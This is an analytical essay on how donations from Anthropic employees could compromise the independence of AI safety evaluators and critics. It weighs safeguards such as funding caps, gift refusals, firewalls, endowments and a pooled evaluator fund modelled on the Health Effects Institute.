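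Advisers who gained from high guesses exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when the guessers knew about the conflict. Those guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. They earned less than guessers who had received no warning, while their advisers earned more. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they feel free to serve themselves once they have warned people, and also to make up for the discount they expect.

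Unlike these advisers, an evaluator of AI models has to publish its reasoning, which other experts may check, and it will want people to believe its next report. The experiment is more relevant to the parts of a report that nobody can check, such as METR's interpretation of data that Anthropic redacted. In those parts, an evaluator that had openly taken money from Anthropic's staff might feel entitled to give the company the benefit of the doubt, and readers would have to guess how much to discount its conclusions.

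In later experiments, reported in 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who heard an adviser disclose a conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing might look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. It should be a minor problem for a written report, but may be a real one when an evaluator briefs a minister in person.

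Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that when advisers could avoid a conflict of interest, those who would have to disclose it often chose to avoid it, and then gave less biased advice. Nonprofits can usually make the same choice, since they can refuse gifts. A group that had to print "Anthropic employees provide 30% of our budget" at the top of every report on the company might decide to do without the money.

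The timing of a refusal also matters. If a nonprofit waits for an offer before deciding whether to accept it, its staff can spend months hoping for one and may write more cautiously in the meantime. METR has told Anthropic's employees in advance that it will not take their donations, so its researchers have no such gifts to lose unless METR changes the rule.

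## Proposals to protect critics' independence

METR can refuse gifts from Anthropic's employees because it has other donors. Groups with fewer alternatives may need weaker protections. The December 2025 comment about biting the hand that feeds them, posted under *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, proposed five:

- Organisations would report how much of their funding comes from donors with large interests in AI.
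- Many would cap the share of their budget that they accept from these donors.
- Groups whose work on AI is especially sensitive would refuse major gifts from them.
- Particularly sensitive groups would get longer funding, or agreements with independent protection against non-renewal.
- Other donors would pay for more "red-teaming" of work on AI, meaning a deliberate search for its faults.

The commenter's definition of these donors covers anyone who still has a role at a leading AI company or keeps a significant part of their wealth in AI shares. It therefore includes former employees who keep a lot of stock, unlike METR's published rule. To apply the definition, a nonprofit would have to ask donors what they own and trust their answers.

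### Reporting and capping the money

A group could publish the share of its income that comes from donors with AI interests, such as 28%, without naming anyone. Donors would keep their privacy, and readers would learn more than they can from a list of names without amounts. This would mainly protect the group's credibility, and it would require little more than some bookkeeping and answering a few awkward questions.

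Like a list of donors, the figure would leave out money that a group only hopes to receive. It could also make honest groups look worse than others. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls the norms for disclosing industry funding in technology studies lenient, and a group that publishes a figure of 28% may look more compromised than one that publishes nothing.

A cap on funding from Anthropic-linked donors limits how much a group can lose by offending them. The hypothetical organisation with a $5 million budget expected $2 million a year from these donors, but a cap of 20% of its budget would limit it to $1 million. If a critical report again cut the chance of receiving the money by 10 percentage points, the expected loss would be $100,000, or 2% of the budget, instead of $200,000.

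The organisation would have to replace the other $1 million or shrink. If it found no new donors, it would shrink by more than $1 million, because the cap is a percentage of its budget and falls as the budget falls. With $3 million from other donors, it could accept only $750,000 from Anthropic-linked ones, which is 20% of $3.75 million. It would lose 25% of its planned budget for certain to avoid a possible loss of 40%, and some directors would reasonably prefer the risk.

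A cap also makes a bad year worse. Suppose the organisation replaces the $1 million, and then one of its other donors withdraws $1 million. It would also have to turn away $250,000 from Anthropic-linked donors. Applying the cap to average income over three years would reduce this effect.

The commenter did not suggest a percentage for the cap. Any cap would do little about donor selection, because donors could give the money that capped groups turn away to groups without caps, which may be friendlier to Anthropic.

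### Refusing large gifts and lengthening grants

METR's ban covers gifts of any size, but the commenter would have sensitive groups refuse only major ones. A group could then accept $500 from an engineer, since a gift that small gives the donor little power over the group. But 100 engineers giving $20,000 each would provide $2 million, so the group would also need to limit the total.

Refusing Anthropic-linked donations removes one motive for self-censorship, and outsiders can easily understand the rule. But it also slows an organization's growth. If the toughest evaluators refuse the money and the most lenient accept it, the lenient ones will probably hire more people and publish more reports, even if no donor has punished anyone.

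Longer funding lets a group accept a donor's money and still criticise the donor. If a donor promises the hypothetical organisation $2 million a year for five years and pays all $10 million at the start, the organisation can't lose that money over anything it publishes in the first year. By the fifth year, however, its director will be thinking about renewal. A rolling agreement would avoid this by keeping three years of funding in place and adding another year annually, so the organisation would always have about three years' notice of a cut.

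The commenter did not explain what independent protection against non-renewal would involve. It could be a panel that hears complaints from groups that lose their funding and can order a final year's payment if it finds that the donor retaliated. The panel would face the same problem Holly Elmore did with Open Philanthropy, because a donor can nearly always give another reason for not renewing. An automatic final payment would be simpler, but it would also reward groups that lost funding for bad work, and donors might make smaller grants to allow for it.

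Redwood Research shows how uneven funding can be without such agreements. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a blog post based on tax filings, reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Accounting may explain part of the fall, because charities generally record a firm multi-year grant in the year a donor promises it. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. It could continue because it had savings, and what remained would have covered a little over two more years of spending at the 2024 rate. Savings of that size protect a critic as well as a long grant does, without requiring a donor's agreement.

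These proposals don't help a group still waiting for its first gift. A director seeking a five-year grant may be even more careful beforehand than one seeking a one-year grant, because she has five times as much to lose.

### Other donors for critical work

The fifth proposal is the only one aimed directly at donor selection. If Anthropic's staff won't fund work that threatens the company, other donors could. The donation match makes this division more natural because it excludes groups that mainly lobby. One effective altruist, who thinks AI safety research has plenty of money, has urged individual donors to stop funding it and support lobbying and advocacy groups instead.

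Critics who replace Anthropic-linked donors with other donors face different pressures. Some of the obvious candidates, such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. A group that relied on money from a campaigning organization such as the Future of Life Institute might hesitate to publish a finding that Anthropic's models were safer than people feared. Having several donors who disagree with one another would protect a critic best.

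A sceptic in the same discussion did not think the December 2025 proposals were urgent. The sceptic doubted that much Anthropic money would flow through effective altruist funds and community groups, since Moskovitz and Tallinn had managed their own giving, and wrote that people could adapt if the money did arrive. The sceptic also offered a $10 bet that three conditions would not all hold by the end of 2026. The first, a listing that valued Anthropic at $200 billion or more, has since been met several times over. The second, more than $100 million in new money from Anthropic employees for effective altruist funds, looks unlikely while most of their shares are locked.

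Waiting to see where the money goes is a poor policy for a group that might have to criticise Anthropic, because hoping for a gift can change what people write before any money arrives. This is a problem even if the sceptic, who may be right, has correctly predicted where the money will go.

### A firewall between donors and grantmakers

The reader who raised the movement's conflict of interest earlier in 2025 suggested a firewall between grantmakers and funders with ties to Anthropic, but gave no details. In a strict version, Anthropic employees would pay into a fund. One team would deal with the donors, and another would choose the grants without knowing who had given or how much. Donors would learn about each grant when the public did.

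This would help reduce grantmakers' caution. The imaginary adviser who hid a pause campaign from a retired banker feared losing an Anthropic engineer as a client. If the person advising the banker didn't know the engineer was a client, that fear would be less likely to affect the advice.

With a firewall, the grantmakers lose the engineer's knowledge of AI, and she loses most of her say in the grants. Many donors would refuse those terms. The firewall could also fail even if everyone followed the rules. Grantmakers who know that half of their fund's money comes from Anthropic's staff can guess which grants would annoy those donors, who can stop giving after reading the published list of grants. A firewall also doesn't address old friendships, such as those between Coefficient Giving's staff and their former boss Holden Karnofsky.

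### Regranting funds or direct requests

Effective altruists disagree about whether nonprofits should approach Anthropic's employees. In *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems*, the forum user ElliotTep urged most nonprofits not to. He argued that if hundreds of organisations each hired fundraisers to contact dozens of employees, they would all spend more on fundraising and the employees would be contacted constantly. Most of the employees he had spoken to preferred relying on a fund manager they trusted to judging charities themselves, and some found the requests stressful. He therefore wanted groups to apply to regranting funds.

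He also worried that direct requests encourage dishonesty. He said people fairly often describe a project in terms of the donor's values when its real goal is something else, or ask for advice when they want money. A donor who notices this will trust the next applicant less. A nonprofit that tailors its description of its goals to an Anthropic engineer may also adjust its opinion of Anthropic.

Abraham Rowe replied that relying on funds would concentrate power "in the hands of a few dozen people". He wrote that there aren't many funds and that their views are too alike. He was mainly concerned with animal welfare, but added that all the AI funds seemed to coordinate quite heavily. He would have liked the advice more if there were many good funds with independent ideas. He praised the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme, which let many more people make grants, but accepted that such programmes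 attract some grift. A funder of animal advocacy who had almost received one of those grants agreed that more experiments would be good, but guessed that the approach also wasted a lot of money.

ElliotTep disclosed in a footnote that he works at Senterra Funders, which recommends animal advocacy funds to Anthropic donors. A commenter called such advisers "fund lobbyists" and said the post could look like an attempt to keep competitors away. The commenter argued that thousands of foundations could claim the same right to approach Anthropic employees, so funds could crowd them almost as badly as individual charities could. ElliotTep conceded that his advice conveniently suited his job, but said that it reflected what employees had told him and that Senterra introduced them to individual charities if they asked. He later limited his main point to employees who had shown no interest in hearing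 from charities directly.

A large advantage of direct requests is that a critic of Anthropic needs only a few sympathetic employees. About half of the company's 5,300 staff have pledged shares. If 1% of those people would support a campaign against their employer's main work, and each gave $50,000, the campaign would receive about $1.3 million, roughly three times PauseAI US's projected budget. But it would have to find those 26 or so people among more than 2,600, and it would have to spend months staying on good terms with staff of the company it wants to stop.

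A critic who applies to a fund does not have to court individual donors. The researchers a fund supports may never learn which employees contributed, and its manager can fund them without asking every donor to approve. But if managers reason alike, a critic refused by one fund may be refused by all of them. How much managers disagree therefore matters more to critics than the number of funds. If five funds each have a 30% chance of supporting a critic, the chance that at least one does is 83% when their managers decide independently, but still 30% when they all make the same decision.

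Funding circles are a possible compromise. Donors in a circle look at applications together, but each decides what to support. Circles already exist for global health and animal welfare, and several people in the discussion liked them. A critic could apply once to a circle of 20 donors and need to persuade only two. Members would still hear one another's opinions, though, and if they were all Anthropic engineers, they would probably disagree little about Anthropic.

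Until the lockups end, funds have a timing advantage over individual donors. One commenter pointed out that funds with other money can make grants after a donor has decided to give but before the payment arrives. A critic who needs money in early 2027 may find a fund easier to deal with than an engineer whose shares are locked.

### What donors could give up

Most of the protections so far ask nonprofits to restrain themselves. Donors could do more, because they hold the power that worries people.

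An endowment would protect a critic most fully, because the donor would have no future funding to withdraw. A critic that spent 4% of its endowment each year would need $50 million to replace the hypothetical organisation's $2 million a year. That is about 0.07% of the $70 billion in employee pledges and matching shares. The critic would have to sell any Anthropic stock it received, or its income would rise and fall with the value of the company it monitored.

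Endowments tie up a lot of money to fund a small amount of work each year. A donor who expects AI to transform the world soon would rather see the $50 million spent by 2031 than have most of it still invested. Endowments also protect both good and bad work. If a group's work deteriorates, donors can't close it by declining to renew its grant.

Donors could instead give irrevocably to a fund with an independent board. Gifts to a donor-advised fund are irrevocable, but the donor still recommends the grants. The board would also need to be independent in practice. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent of OpenAI, owns 26% of the company, and the two have largely overlapping boards. Judith Bell, a chief impact officer at a San Francisco organisation, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* that this "does not speak to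 independent decision-making". More than 60 organisations formed a coalition over concerns about OpenAI's charitable assets.

Anthropic could let outsiders choose some or all of the people who award its Public Benefit Fund's grants, and bar those grantmakers from joining the company for several years afterwards. That would make the fund a safer source of money for evaluators, although many would still be wise to refuse it while Anthropic owned the fund.

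If donors sold their Anthropic shares and gave the cash, the charity would never have a stake in the company. But an American donor who sells first usually owes capital gains tax, which a gift of the shares avoids. If tax took 30% of a $1 million holding that had cost almost nothing, the charity would receive $700,000 instead of $1 million, and the donor might also lose the match. A charity can get nearly the same protection by accepting the shares and selling them at once.

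Neither sale changes the donor's interests much if she keeps the rest of her stock. A donor who sold her whole stake in Anthropic and left the company would no longer have a financial reason to punish critics, and she would fall outside the December 2025 definition. Few employees are likely to do both to protect a nonprofit's independence.

Employees could also fund groups they disagree with. An early hire who directs $8 million, including the match, could set aside 5% for critics of the company. That is $400,000, almost as much as PauseAI US expected to spend in a year. To avoid choosing only the mildest critics, she could let someone outside Anthropic pick them.

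It is odd to ask a person to pay for a campaign she thinks would do harm. Her money would be better spent on work whose conclusions she can't predict, such as an investigation into whether Anthropic's risk reports are accurate. A critic that accepted the $400,000 would also acquire a conflict of interest it had so far avoided. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. He thought AI companies would struggle to resist competitive pressure without industry-wide accountability mechanisms.

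### Government and other outside money

Governments and foundations outside effective altruism could fund critics without the cooperation of Anthropic's donors. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, the March 2026 essay on donor capture, names the British and American AI safety institutes and the bodies that enforce the EU's AI Act. It also lists the Templeton, Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan foundations as funders that have begun to support work on AI safety and governance, but gives no amounts. The government bodies it names do testing or enforcement themselves, so a large budget for one of them would not necessarily fund independent nonprofits.

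Governments and unrelated donors could have to provide more than $700 million a year to remain a larger source of AI safety funding than Anthropic's employees. The employees would add that amount each year if they gave the field a tenth of their $70 billion in pledges and matching shares over ten years. In the discussion of regranting funds, one commenter guessed that total spending on AI safety is more than $500 million a year.

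Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger doubts that governments will move quickly enough. According to TNW, he thinks philanthropy should pay for guardrails until regulators are ready, and he said the British and American institutes have struggled to keep staff. Berger runs the field's main private funder, so he is hardly neutral about philanthropy's role, but a nonprofit that needs to pay salaries in 2027 can't wait for a new government programme.

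The OpenAI Foundation has the money now and planned to spend at least $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. It could fund scrutiny of Anthropic without fear of Anthropic-linked donors. But its wealth comes mostly from shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, so readers would have good reason to wonder whether a critical report had served OpenAI's interests.

### The Health Effects Institute

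Since 1980, American carmakers have paid for independent research into the harm their products do. They share the cost with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) through the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum 2022), by HEI's then president, traces the institute to a 1977 law that made vehicle companies test the health effects of their emissions. Relations between the agency and the industry were poor, and each side produced science to defend its own position, so the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to try a different approach.

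HEI keeps its sponsors away from the results in several steps:

1. The EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of the board. The board then appoints a research committee and a separate review committee without asking the sponsors to approve them.
2. Sponsors and others suggest priorities for a five-year plan.
3. HEI invites proposals, outside experts assess them, and the research committee chooses among them. The board approves the choice after checking how the committee made it.
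4. The review committee examines the finished study and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
5. HEI publishes the study and the commentary, whether the findings are positive or negative.

A carmaker can therefore influence which subjects HEI studies, but it can't choose the researchers or suppress their findings. It also can't easily punish a particular researcher, because it pays HEI rather than the researcher. This protects against self-censorship. The arrangement also helps HEI's credibility, because its other main sponsor is the industry's regulator.

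The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has published findings that its sponsors might not have welcomed. Industry groups and lawmakers questioned two studies that linked fine particles to early death and had supported stricter air standards in 1997. HEI had independent researchers reanalyse the studies, and in 2000 the reanalysis confirmed the original findings. *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a more recent HEI study, which found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies. The report also lists 19 vehicle and engine makers among the sponsors of HEI's research programme. HEI chose these examples itself and has reason to pick flattering ones, but an institute controlled by its sponsors would have been unlikely to produce such findings.

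The balance between the sponsors may be weakening. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* page describes its funding from the EPA and the motor industry as typically balanced. The EPA awarded the institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to the agency's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The grants database HigherGov lists the current five-year award, which began in September 2025, at $15 million, which is 40% less before adjusting for inflation.

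The new award, at $3 million a year, would cover about a fifth of HEI's total revenue, which Cause IQ's *Health Effects Institute (HEI)* gives as $15.0 million for 2023. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 379806* (2026) shows that HEI spent only $1.9 million of federal money in the year to June 2025. HEI's total includes separate programmes with other sponsors, so funding for its core research may be closer to an even split. Still, a government can quickly reduce its half, which is a risk for any plan that relies on government money to balance the AI industry's.

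### What a copy for AI would need

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes the nearest equivalent for AI. Each leading company would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which at the time meant roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would move to a different company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference. Companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

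If five companies joined, the fund would have $50 million to $250 million a year. Even the lower figure is more than the $36.6 million grant that Redwood relies on. Anthropic could no longer choose its own evaluator or stop paying one it disliked. But it could still leave the fund, and with so few contributors, its departure would hurt far more than the loss of one carmaker out of 19.

A legal duty to fund research would make it harder for companies to withdraw. The carmakers were legally required to pay for health research anyway, so sharing the cost of credible research was attractive. Koivula and Tlaie's proposal includes no such duty and begins with voluntary contributions. Anthropic might accept a legal duty. It argued on its page about donating to Public First Action that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims and impose civil penalties.

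Evaluators would also need guaranteed access to models. An HEI researcher can measure the air beside a motorway without a carmaker's permission, but METR can't examine an unreleased model unless the company that built it agrees. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* similarly notes that technology companies restrict the data outsiders need. A fund that paid evaluators would reduce the financial pressure on them, but Anthropic could still exert pressure by controlling access to its models.

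HEI's careful procedure also takes time. Six years after its launch, HEI had completed four projects and had 49 under way, according to *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by Congress's auditors at the GAO. An AI company may replace a model several times before such a study appears. Koivula and Tlaie's fund could move faster by approving evaluators in advance and assigning them when a company is about to release a model.

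Even a well-designed AI institute modeled on HEI would not help every critic. HEI takes no policy positions because its board fears that, if it did, people would read its later findings as support for those positions. An AI institute with the same rule could fund METR's model testing but not PauseAI US's campaigns against building models, so campaigners would still need donors who share their goals.

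HEI has extended its model to oil and gas research. According to HEI Energy's *Sponsors* page, its sponsors include ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton alongside the EPA and a private foundation, and all of the research is selected and reviewed independently of them. KEYT reported that the nonprofit Common Sense Media is launching a Youth AI Safety Institute, an independent testing lab with industry backing. It will study risks to children and teenagers, so it won't replace evaluators who look for catastrophic risks.

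### Who has adopted the proposals

Organisations have mostly adopted the protections they can impose on themselves, but there has been much less progress on those that require a donor to give up control.

| Proposal | Adoption by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Report the share of income from AI-linked donors | No known case in this form, though Epoch AI lists large donations, nearly all with amounts |
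| Cap that share | FAR.AI caps company money, but not employees' gifts |
| Refuse major gifts | METR and the Tarbell Center refuse gifts from AI companies' employees |
| Protect critics against non-renewal | No known case |
| Have other donors pay for criticism | Partly: the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund support PauseAI US |
| Put a firewall between donors and grantmakers | No known case |
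| Add funds with different views | Coefficient Giving has asked for more funders |
| Endow critics or give through an independent board | No known case among Anthropic-linked donors |
| Pool industry money for evaluators | No general fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie proposed, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly |

Donors can arrange these protections more easily in the few months before the lockups end in spring 2027, while no nonprofit yet depends on their money. An employee could agree now to a long grant, an outside board or a share of her donations for critics. Later, she would be negotiating with groups that already need her money and may be reluctant to ask for protection from her.
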